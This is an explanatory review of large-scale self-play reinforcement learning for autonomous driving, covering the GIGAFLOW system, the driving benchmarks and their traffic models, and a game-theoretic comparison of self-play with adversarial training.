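# Large-scale self-play for driving policies: robustness and human compatibility without an explicit adversary

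## Self-play, driving simulators and the standard tests

Self-play trains a program for a task that involves others by having copies of the program fill the other roles. Researchers used it to build superhuman players of chess and Go. In self-play for driving, one neural network controls all the cars in a simulated road network, and each car has its own destination. No car gains anything when another crashes. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driver this way at Apple, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without showing it any human driving. The driver then beat the best specialist systems on three standard tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, with no training or tuning for any of them (zero-shot testing).

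The result was a surprise because much of the field had expected recorded human driving to play a key role in training such systems. It is still unclear whether training among many other learners makes a driver robust, and if so, among which other drivers. The GIGAFLOW driver trained only among copies of itself. People presumably drive differently from those copies, and so do the simple formulas that move the cars in most tests, so a good score is hard to interpret without knowing who or what controlled the other cars.

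### Learning from rewards and learning from people

A policy maps what a driver observes to an action. Here it is a neural network that takes in a description of the road, the route and the nearby traffic and outputs a choice such as braking gently or steering left. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its choices are good, and there are two main ways to define "good".

In reinforcement learning the policy learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that it receives after each step. The reward can be very plain. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their simulated drivers +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The policy's objective is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

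$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far ahead planning is worthwhile. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds, so a reward about three and a half minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, a reward would lose half its value in two seconds, and the policy would have little incentive to take a detour around a blocked road. Discounting also encourages the policy to hurry, because reaching a destination sooner is worth more.

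Both teams trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds. The current policy acts for a while, usually in many simulated worlds at once, and the computer stores what happened. An estimator called the critic predicts the return to expect from each situation. The update then makes actions that turned out better than the critic predicted more probable in similar situations, and those that turned out worse less probable. The updated policy collects new experience for the next round. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much one round can change the policy. A big update based on one batch of experience can ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. On seven simulated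 robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The second figure is negative because performance collapsed on one of the seven tasks.

Imitation learning uses no reward. Engineers record what people observed and did, then fit the policy to give the same action in the same situation. The simplest version is called behavioural cloning. Imitation suits driving because the recordings include what people do at a four-way stop, for example, so nobody has to write it down as a rule. But the recordings mostly show competent people driving normally, so they contain little about how to recover from a mistake no competent person would have made.

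### Why small errors compound

That gap hardly shows in an open-loop test. The car follows the human's recorded path regardless of what the policy proposes, and the score measures how close each proposal came to the human's choice. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the policy's action, and the next observation depends on it.

Suppose a policy turns slightly too little in a bend. In an open-loop test, the error is a few centimetres, and the car is back on the human's line at the next step. In a closed-loop test, the car is now slightly too far out, a position that is rarer in the recordings, so the next action is likely to be a little worse, and the one after that worse again. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which documents the full nuPlan benchmark, describes this as compounding error that carries the car outside its training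 data, a problem known as covariate shift. As an invented example, a policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 80 in an eight-second scene. If each has a 1% chance of starting a series of errors it cannot recover from, the policy gets through the scene only 45% of the time, though an open-loop score would show it right in 99% of its decisions.

Measured collision rates are less dramatic. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, ran several cloned policies in a closed loop, and the best collided in 4.59% of scenes, compared with 0.67% for recorded human trajectories played through the same set of controls. Compounding error may not explain all of the difference, because a cloned policy can also make mistakes in situations covered by its training data.

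Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the policy trains in a closed loop from the start. It makes its own mistakes thousands of times and learns how to recover from them. This requires a simulator, and something has to control the other cars in it. Self-play uses copies of the policy to do this during training, while the tests use other methods.

### Who controls the other cars

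| Test | What moves the other cars | Can they respond to the tested driver? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Hand-written rules, plus staged events | Yes, by rule | Share of the route completed, reduced for infractions |
| nuPlan, reactive challenge | A car-following formula, along lane centres | By changing speed | Safety, progress, traffic rules, comfort |
| Waymax with reactive traffic | The same kind of formula, along recorded paths | By changing speed | Collisions, leaving the road, progress |
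| Log replay | Recordings of people | No | Depends on the study, usually collisions |
| WOSAC | The system under test | Yes | Likeness to recorded behaviour |

CARLA is the most heavily staged of these tests. Its routes run for 1 to 3 km through synthetic towns and take several minutes. Other vehicles follow rules and can change lanes, and the tested driver triggers staged events as it approaches certain points, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The designers took these events from an American road-safety catalogue of pre-crash situations. The scoring penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

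The nuPlan and Waymax tests are much shorter, 8 to 14 seconds and under 100 metres, but they start from real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The simulator places every road user where the recording had it, and then the tested policy takes over one car. The score for a scene combines two kinds of measure:

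$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers *m* cover at-fault collisions (those the scoring rule attributes to the tested driver), staying on the drivable area, making progress and driving in the right direction. Any of them can bring the whole score to zero. The weighted average covers time to collision and progress along the route (weight 5 each), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A driver that fails only on comfort therefore scores 14/16, or 0.875, while one that causes a serious crash can score zero however smoothly it drove beforehand. The score does not account for red lights, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, and a driver that runs one can even raise its score by making more progress.

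Waymax is a simulator that Waymo, the robotaxi company, built on its own recordings. Its collision measure is blunter than nuPlan's because it counts any overlap between the outlines of two road users, whoever caused it. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one by multiplying the distance driven relative to the human's, capped at 100%, by the share of scenes free of collisions and road departures.

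### The Intelligent Driver Model

In both nuPlan's reactive challenge and the Waymax test, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the speed of the other cars. It dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In the simplified form they used, a car's acceleration is

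$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it would hold on an empty road, *s* the gap to the car in front and Δ*v* the speed at which that gap is closing. The constant *a* is the maximum acceleration, *b* a comfortable braking rate, *T* the time gap to the car in front and *s*₀ the gap kept at a standstill. The exponent δ is usually 4. The first two terms in the bracket make the car accelerate, then ease off as it nears *v*₀. The last term makes it brake when the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap *s**.

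With the freeway values of Treiber and colleagues (*T* = 1.6 s, *a* = 0.73 m/s², *b* = 1.67 m/s², *v*₀ = 120 km/h) and a standing distance of 2 metres, a car moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) has a desired gap of 18 metres behind another car at the same speed. If the car in front is standing still, the closing speed raises the desired gap to about 63 metres. At an actual distance of 30 metres, the formula then gives braking of about 2.5 m/s², which is firm but far from an emergency stop.

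This is a good model of following a car in a lane. Its braking rule avoids rear-end collisions, and each constant corresponds to something measurable on a real road. But the equation includes only one other vehicle, the one directly ahead. It doesn't cover steering, changing lanes, a car coming from the side, or two drivers working out who goes first. Treiber and colleagues deliberately left out lane changes because the jams they studied did not depend on them. Benchmark designers later applied the formula to city junctions by adding a path for each car to follow. nuPlan uses the centre of the lane, while Waymax uses the path the recorded human took.

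As a result, IDM traffic is too easy for a driver who cuts in front of an IDM car, which can be relied on to brake, and too hard for one who meets it from the side, where it may not react at all. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, measured some of these effects by running the same planner for eight seconds among different kinds of traffic. The IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other (0.17%, against 0.40% in the recordings). Yet the collision rate for the tested car was 2.33% among IDM cars, compared with 1.53% among replayed recordings and 1.45% among traffic that a neural network had learned from data. The IDM cars also moved in less varied ways, with a diversity index of 0.841 against 0.988 for the recordings. Peng and colleagues built the learned traffic and propose it as a replacement, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the lack of reaction to cars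 from the side follows from the IDM equation alone.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their policy beat earlier systems on recorded scenarios "amidst human drivers". That phrase somewhat overstates how human the other cars were in these two tests. People supplied the cars' starting positions, and in Waymax their paths, but the formula controlled when they sped up and braked, which accounts for most of the interaction in traffic.

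### Recorded people who cannot react

Log replay also keeps the human timing, since every other road user repeats its recorded trajectory whatever the tested car does. This is about as realistic as simulation gets while the tested car stays close to what the original driver did. If it brakes earlier or takes another lane, the others don't react, and some drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of that benchmark, cites earlier work in which this lack of reaction caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. Even in nuPlan's reactive challenge, pedestrians and cyclists are still replayed. Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

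Cornelisse and colleagues report at-fault collisions separately from total collisions, so that the tested car is not penalized when a replayed car hits it from behind. This is sensible, but the result then depends on a rule for assigning blame.

According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), because replayed cars never deviate from their route, they heavily overstate the aggressiveness of real drivers. IDM cars are "overly accommodating", and real drivers fall somewhere between the two.

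An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They used reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, to train one driver among IDM cars and another among replayed ones, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The driver trained among IDM cars collided in 6.50% of scenes with IDM traffic and 25.15% with replayed traffic. The one trained among replayed cars collided in 8.67% of scenes with replayed traffic and 4.91% with IDM traffic, so it did better than the first driver even in the traffic the first had trained in. Fu and colleagues suspect that the first driver learned to exploit partners (other road users) that stop for it, and so had little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. Both drivers were simple baselines that had not been heavily tuned, and each trained with one fixed kind of partner, unlike in self-play. Still, the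 first driver's collision rate nearly quadrupled when only the partners changed, and testing it only with IDM traffic would not have revealed this.

### Scoring likeness to people

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) measures something else. Here the system under test controls every road user in the scene, up to 128 of them, for eight seconds, and the score reflects how well the simulated traffic matches what people did. Montali and colleagues start from the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded futures,

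$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(\text{future}_i \mid \text{past}_i),$$

where *q* is the probability that the simulated traffic assigns to what really happened next in scene *i*. A whole traffic scene has too many dimensions for anyone to estimate this directly. The system therefore simulates each scene many times, and the scorer checks how probable the recorded values of nine simpler quantities are among the simulated ones. Four of them describe motion (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), and the rest describe distance to other objects, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge and leaving the road. The results combine into one realism score, in which, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains, collisions carry extra weight.

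Under the 2023 definitions, the recorded human trajectories score 0.722, not 1, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that leaving every road user parked scores 0.50. Most of the interesting differences therefore lie within about 0.2 points. The score also does not reward safety as such. The scoring software counts about 30% of the recorded pedestrians as colliding with something, presumably in large part because people walk close together and the boxes drawn around them overlap. A system would have to reproduce those collisions to get a perfect score.

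No test described here has a live human driver in the other car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all their work in simulation and say that claims about physical roads must wait for methods of transferring the policy to them. Cornelisse and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations, since replays and IDM cars are only proxies for people. These proxies could make a policy look worse or better than it would among real drivers. A real driver might brake and prevent a crash that a replayed car would not avoid, or might hesitate at a manoeuvre that an IDM car would have accepted.

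## Learning among other learners instead of against an adversary

Self-play treats driving as a game in the mathematical sense. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum. Two drivers can both lose by crashing or both gain by merging smoothly. It was therefore not obvious that a method that worked for board games would also work for driving.

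### A game with many drivers

The usual model is a partially observed stochastic game. At each step *t* the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes the position, speed and destination of all *N* cars. Driver *i* receives only an observation $o^i_t$, such as the nearby cars and road edges, and picks an action $a^i_t$. All drivers act at the same moment, and their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and everyone's reward:

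$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^N_t),\qquad r^i_t=r^i(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^N_t)$$

Each driver maximizes its own discounted return and gains nothing from anyone else's, but that return depends on what all the others do.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) puts 32 cars in each scene and gives each car 91 possible actions (7 levels of acceleration combined with 13 steering angles). The cars have more than 10⁶² joint actions at every step, far too many to search. Self-play avoids the search by using one network to choose each car's action from that car's observation alone.

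### What self-play and adversarial training optimize

Write θ for the numbers inside the network. The self-play objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^i_t\ \Big|\ \text{car } i \text{ uses } \pi_\theta,\ \text{the others use } \pi_{\bar\theta}\Big],\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow\theta$$

Each round of training improves θ as if the other cars' behaviour were fixed, then copies the updated θ to all of them. If training settles on a policy, no car could do better by driving differently while the others keep following it. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

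Adversarial training gives some other road user the opposite reward. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) states the standard form, in which the adversary's behaviour ψ minimizes what the driver maximizes:

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\ \Big|\ \text{the driver uses } \pi_\theta,\ \text{the adversary uses } \psi\Big]$$

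The solution to this minimax objective is the policy with the highest worst-case return across the other road users it might encounter.

In a two-player zero-sum game, learning to play well against other learners and learning to withstand an adversary lead to the same strategies. A chess program in equilibrium with itself is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, against any other opponent. In a general-sum game, the two objectives can lead to different strategies.

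### Two cars at a merge

Suppose two cars reach a point where two lanes merge, and each must choose to go or yield. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the car whose choices label the rows.

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Car yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Take the worst case first. If the car goes with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

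- −10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p* when the other car goes
- 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p* when the other car yields

An adversary would choose the action that gives the car the lower of its two expected payoffs, 1 − 11*p* and 2*p*. The first falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the guaranteed payoff is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 1/13. The car then yields twelve times out of thirteen and earns 2/13 on average, about 0.15, whatever its partner does. Always yielding would guarantee only 0, because the partner might yield too.

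Now each car pursues its own payoff. If the other car goes with probability *q*, going is worth −10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 12*q*, and yielding is worth *q*. Going is better when *q* is below 2/13 and yielding is better when it is above, so there are two stable outcomes, each with one car going and the other yielding. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both cars go with probability 2/13 and neither can gain by changing. This equilibrium is poor because both cars yield 72% of the time (121/169) and crash 2.4% of the time (4/169), and each again earns only 2/13 on average.

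The worst-case driver goes half as often as a driver in the symmetric equilibrium because it guards against a partner who will accept a crash in order to cause one. It gives up more for this protection as crashes get worse. If a crash is worth −100 instead of −10, the driver goes once in 103 merges and its guarantee shrinks to 2/103, about 0.02. When one car goes and the other yields, the payoffs are still 2 and 1, since nobody crashes.

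To reach those outcomes, the cars need a way to tell their roles apart. Two copies of one policy that observe the same thing must choose "go" with the same probability, so they cannot reliably have only one car go. If they can see which car is further ahead, they can learn that the leader goes. With each car leading half the time, that convention is worth 1.5 per merge, almost ten times the guaranteed amount. But "the car behind goes" would work equally well between copies, and a driver that learned one rule may crash into a driver that learned the other. Self-play finds a policy that works well with its own copies, but that policy lacks the guarantee it would have in a zero-sum game.

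Even identical copies earn less than they could when each maximizes its own return. If both go with the same probability *p*, each earns 3*p* − 13*p*² on average, which peaks at *p* = 3/26, below the equilibrium value of 2/13. Self-interested cars therefore go a little too often, since neither counts the harm to the other. Training on the sum of all returns would remove this difference, but it would change the objective.

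### Why an adversary needs limits

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe how adversaries with no limits create scenes in which the driver crashes whatever it does. Every action then has about the same bad return, so the update can't distinguish better actions from worse ones, and the policy collapses into overcaution. In the merge game, such an adversary would be a partner that rams the car even when the car yields. Mei and colleagues therefore aim for scenes that at least one possible policy could get through safely.

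*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* instead keeps the adversary close to ordinary traffic. Within that limit, the best adversary chooses a trajectory *Y* for the other car with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\ \propto\ P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where *J*(*Y*) is the return the driver gets when it meets that trajectory. With τ = 1, if two trajectories are equally common in normal traffic and one costs the driver 2 points more, the adversary picks the costly one about 7.4 times as often. A smaller τ moves it towards the worst case, and a larger one towards normal traffic.

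Self-play has a limit of this kind built in, because the partner also loses 10 points in a crash. The partner therefore usually leaves the driver a way to avoid a collision, but the driver can come to depend on this. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, where the cars became blocked in 17% of the scenarios. In one typical case, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another approached. The policy's car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues list excessive reliance on other drivers' cooperation among the likely causes of their poor benchmark results.

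### Where the pressure comes from

Without an adversary, something else has to make training hard, and part of the difficulty comes from scarce road space. Two cars heading for the same gap are in conflict even if neither is adversarial, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put up to 150 road users on maps with as little as 4 km of lanes. Short recorded scenes create much less of this conflict. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) trained on nine-second Waymo scenes in which cars seldom interact. Their self-play policies collided more often in scenes chosen for dense interaction, and the researchers suspect this is because the policies had only occasionally practised difficult coordination.

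The task is also harder because a GIGAFLOW driver observes its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their destinations or priorities. An approaching car may go straight on or turn across the driver's path, so the driver has to act in a way that works in either case.

The partners also change during training. The network starts out random, and Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues report frequent crashes in this phase. Every self-play driver therefore begins among terrible drivers that nobody had to script. Later its partners improve, and it has to compete for gaps with more skilled drivers. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe this as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, producing harder interactions without manual design.

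The idea has a longer history in multi-agent learning research. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, coined "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that arises because several learners keep adapting to one another. Their example is a solitaire version of Go, in which the player places black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it the game that people have played for millennia.

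But Leibo and colleagues do not guarantee that the challenges will continue. In games with few strategies, they expect learning to approach a Nash equilibrium. In others, such as rock-paper-scissors, learning can cycle, with each strategy returning once the learners have forgotten how to beat it. They note that successful self-play systems generally prevent this by keeping a varied set of older policies as opponents.

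Unlike a better Go opponent, which is always harder to beat, a better driver is often easier to share a road with, because it notices the other car's mistake and brakes. As all the drivers become competent and polite, the policy can meet fewer difficult situations and may lose skills it no longer needs. So the claim that better traffic means harder interactions holds when cars compete for a gap, but it may well fail when a car has to recover from another driver's error.

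Some evidence suggests that the pressure does fade. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from a policy with 100 billion steps of self-play experience and found that further self-play brought diminishing returns. The policy had mastered common situations early and kept repeating its remaining failures. Most of these were timeouts, in which a car kept yielding or stayed in a deadlock until time ran out. These cars were stuck in the "both yield" cell of the merge game, which carries no immediate penalty for either car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues likewise found that ordinary driving came to dominate their training data and that the policy learned almost nothing from it.

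Training among other learners does not always produce a better driving policy. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled the tested car and up to ten others in training with one trained to control a single car. The two did about equally well on average over six closed-loop tests, and self-play gave no consistent advantage. The self-play policy had 4,800 training updates and the other had 2,400. Both trained in a simulator with several kinds of traffic, so the single-car policy already had some variety in the traffic around it.

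### Keeping the pressure up

Researchers have tried several remedies short of a full adversary. GIGAFLOW deliberately keeps some of its drivers erratic by varying what each one is rewarded for. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a teacher policy proposes scenes that it can pass but the learner fails. Wei and colleagues return a failed car to an earlier moment and have it retry in other driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They keep a retry only if the car completes its task without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it originally did. They then train the normal policy to imitate the retries they keep.

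Marvi and colleagues come closest to using an explicit adversary. In every training episode, half the cars receive an extra reward for confusing their three nearest neighbours. The researchers measure confusion by running the network five times with random parts switched off and comparing how much the outputs differ. The reward depends on the increase in this disagreement rather than its level, so a car cannot get it simply by approaching a neighbour that was already confused. The other half receive only the ordinary driving reward, with nothing extra for staying unconfused, so the game is not zero-sum.

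Marvi and colleagues tested their policy in nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, without further training. It reached its goal in 99.24% of cases, against 98.27% for plain self-play, and its collision rate was practically the same (9.53% against 9.61%). In Waymo scenes where the policy controlled every car, it collided slightly more often than plain self-play (2.25% against 1.92%). Training with confusing partners seems to have helped it finish more of its journeys, which is useful because many self-play failures are standoffs, but these results do not show that it became safer.

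### The first self-play drivers

Self-play for driving began on a much smaller scale. In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) at Apple simulated a "zipper" merge, a short stretch of road where some cars on the left need to move right and some on the right need to move left. He took the road's shape from a satellite image. Each car could steer, accelerate and use its turn signals. Its reward was +100 for reaching its destination, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road.

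Tang trained driving policies in three stages. The first policy learned among rule-based cars, which could follow a lane and change lanes when they found a gap. It succeeded in 94.8% of merges in that traffic, but only 77.2% when learned drivers replaced half of the rule-based cars. Tang attributes the drop to training among cars that always yield, which teaches a policy to be extremely aggressive. Fu and colleagues later suspected something similar of their driver trained among IDM cars. In the second and third stages, Tang trained new policies among a mixture of rule-based cars, policies from earlier stages and copies of the current policy. In the same half-and-half traffic, the second-stage policy succeeded in 91.2% of merges and the third-stage policy in 94.8%.

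These figures are a better guide than the headline improvement from 63% to 98%. The 63% is the success rate of the rule-based cars among themselves, while the 98% is the final policy's success rate in the mixture it had trained with. Self-play made the driver more adaptable, but in the original traffic of only rule-based cars, the final policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, no better than the first policy.

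In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) asked which conditions make drivers adopt rules. All their cars shared one policy and received +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision, plus small penalties for jerky or slow driving. Training maximized the sum of the cars' returns. A car alone at a junction had no need to follow the traffic signal. With more cars present, they violated the signal less often and began to keep to lanes. Noise in the simulated distance sensor had a similar effect up to a point, presumably because drivers who can't see well gain more from rules that make others predictable, but training converged poorly when 75% of the sensor's rays were missing. At a junction copied from a real map, the first car to arrive left first about 85% of the time.

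This supports the view that crowding and uncertainty can create pressure without an attacker. It is weaker evidence about selfish drivers, since the summed objective already counts the harm one car does to another.

*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) introduced a driving simulator that takes its maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings of real roads. Each driver has a 120-degree view that other vehicles can block. The paper describes the task as "mixed-motive", between pure competition and pure cooperation. After 3 billion steps, the shared policy reached 71.7% of its goals and collided with a vehicle or road edge in 20.3% of cases. A behavioural-cloning policy reached 25.3% of its goals and collided in 38.2% of cases.

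The failures came mainly from interactions between vehicles. About a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed another vehicle's, and the collision rate rose sharply with the number of crossings. The policy had learned to drive to a destination but not to deal with other vehicles. Vinitsky and colleagues also mixed policies from separate training runs in the same scenes and found no sign that they were incompatible, though policies this weak may not yet have developed conventions that could clash.

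Three years later, Cornelisse and colleagues reported that self-play policies reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, with collisions and road departures together below 0.8%. Training took about 2 billion steps, fewer than Vinitsky and colleagues had used, so more steps cannot explain the improvement. The task was easier in some ways, because the simulated drivers could see up to 50 metres in all directions and only had to come within 2 metres of the destination, while Nocturne also required roughly the right speed and heading. Cornelisse and colleagues also used a faster simulator, which let them train on batches of 800 different scenes at a time.

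## How GIGAFLOW trains its drivers

Most earlier self-play cars drove for seconds at a time on short stretches of road. A GIGAFLOW driver stays in traffic for up to six minutes and must find its own way to a destination that may be across town. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the parts of the system fairly simple, but much of the difficulty comes from putting drivers with random vehicles and priorities in the same traffic on random maps, and from the large amount of driving.

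### Worlds, starts and destinations

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight GPUs. Each world has between 1 and 150 road users. The maps are eight synthetic towns from CARLA, with 136 km of lanes in total. Stretching, skewing and mirroring these towns gives 128 variants. Mirroring also moves the traffic to the other side of the road, which presumably helps in Singapore, one of nuPlan's four cities.

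To start an episode, the simulator draws random positions, headings and vehicle sizes and rejects any vehicle that extends past the road edge. It also corrects for the tendency of random placement to put too many cars on wide roads. It then adds the vehicles one at a time, redrawing any that overlap an earlier one, because 150 independent draws on a small map would almost always include an overlap. Lengths run from 0.8 to 7 metres and widths from 0.8 to 3 metres, so the same procedure produces road users as small as a pedestrian and as large as a small lorry.

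Each road user receives a final goal and up to three waypoints on the way, and what happens between these points is unscripted. The first point can be anywhere on the map. Each later one is normally 20 to 200 metres from the one before, in a lane that points in roughly the same direction, so the sequence resembles a route somebody might drive.

The physics is basic. Vehicles move in two dimensions, and the simulator looks up their height afterwards so that a car on a bridge does not collide with one underneath. It detects collisions without simulating the impact. At 20 m/s a car covers 6 metres in one 0.3-second step and could pass through another undetected, so the simulator checks the paths of both cars' corners between steps as well as the cars' positions at the end of each step.

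### What a driver observes

A driver observes its own speed, acceleration, steering angle and size, and its position and angle in the lane. It receives the map as two sets of points. One set marks the lanes every 40 metres, up to 200 metres away, and the other marks the nearby road edges about every metre. Each lane point also gives the remaining distance to the next goal, which the simulator calculates in advance with a shortest-path algorithm. These distances ignore traffic, so the driver has to learn when a blocked road makes a detour worthwhile. During training, the simulator randomly withholds half of the lane points and 40% of the edge points, which saves memory and imitates imperfect sensors.

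The driver observes the position, heading, velocity and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. It does not observe their goals, accelerations or reward weights, or how sharply their vehicles respond to the controls. The simulator does not model blocked views, so the driver can observe road users behind buildings. The limit of 20 neighbours is only a rough substitute for blocked views.

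The network has no memory either, so each decision depends only on the current observation. A person who had watched the car in front weave for a minute would leave it extra room, but a GIGAFLOW driver can't use that history. Accelerations are hidden too, so the driver can't tell a car that has just begun to brake from one travelling steadily at the same speed, and it has to leave enough room for either case.

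### Twelve actions and two networks

Every 0.3 seconds the driver picks one of 12 actions. Each action sets the lengthwise and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It combines one of four lengthwise values (−15, −4, 0 or +4 m/s³) with one of three sideways values (−4, 0 or +4 m/s³).

Cars can brake hard sooner than they can reach full acceleration. For a car with average responses, one step at a jerk of −15 m/s³ changes a steady speed into braking at 4.5 m/s², close to the simulator's limit of 5 m/s². Reaching the usual maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s² takes three steps. A car that is already speeding up needs an extra step before it brakes, because the simulator sets the acceleration to zero whenever it would change sign. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this rule makes it easier for cars to wait in place or hold a constant speed.

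Vehicles also differ in how they handle. Their response to throttle and steering varies between 0.8 and 1.25 times the normal value, and their top speed varies between 48 and 108 km/h. Each GIGAFLOW driver receives its vehicle's handling values as input. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the system, hid similar values from their drivers, which had to drive without knowing exactly how their cars would respond.

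GIGAFLOW trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic, each with about 3 million parameters. The networks have nearly the same design but share no parameters. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that keeping the parameters separate gave more robust policies.

The network must handle a varying number of neighbours in no particular order. A small network turns each neighbour's data into a list of numbers, and the next step keeps only the largest value at each position across these lists. The result has the same length for 3 neighbours as for 20, whatever their order, so testers can let a trained driver observe more than 20 without changing the network. The lane points, road edges and stop lines each go through the same kind of processing. Three layers of 1,024 units then turn the combined result into probabilities for the 12 actions or, in the critic, into a predicted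 return.

### The reward

The reward adds up the terms in this table, where *v* is the car's speed in m/s.

| Term | When it applies | Amount | Range in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Within *d* metres of a waypoint, or of the final goal at under 3 m/s | +1 | *d*: 2 to 12 |
| Collision | On hitting another road user | −(*a* + 0.1*v*) | *a*: 0 to 3 |
| Off road | On leaving the road | −*b* | *b*: 0 to 3 |
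| Red light | On crossing a stop line at red | −*c* | *c*: 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Each step, for each limit exceeded on acceleration (3 m/s²) or jerk (5 m/s³) | −*k* | *k*: 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Continuously; mainly a penalty for driving against the lane, which can grow with speed | Weight *w* per second | *w*: 0.00025 to 0.025; speed factor: 0 to 1 |
| Lane centre | Continuously, by distance from a preferred line | Weight *u* per second | *u*: 0.00025 to 0.0075; line: up to 0.5 m off centre |
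| Progress | While driving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | Up to +0.0025 per second | Fixed |
| Reversing | While moving backwards | −*z* per second | *z*: 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Time | While moving | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

The reward depends mostly on reaching goals and avoiding crashes. Six minutes of uninterrupted progress earns at most 0.9, less than reaching a single waypoint. The smaller terms mainly help early in training, when cars seldom reach a goal, and later affect details such as where in the lane the cars drive.

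For a collision at 10 m/s, a cautious driver with *a* = 3 receives −(3 + 1) = −4, which cancels the reward from four goals. A reckless driver with *a* = 0.1 receives −(0.1 + 1) = −1.1, which cancels only slightly more than the reward from one goal.

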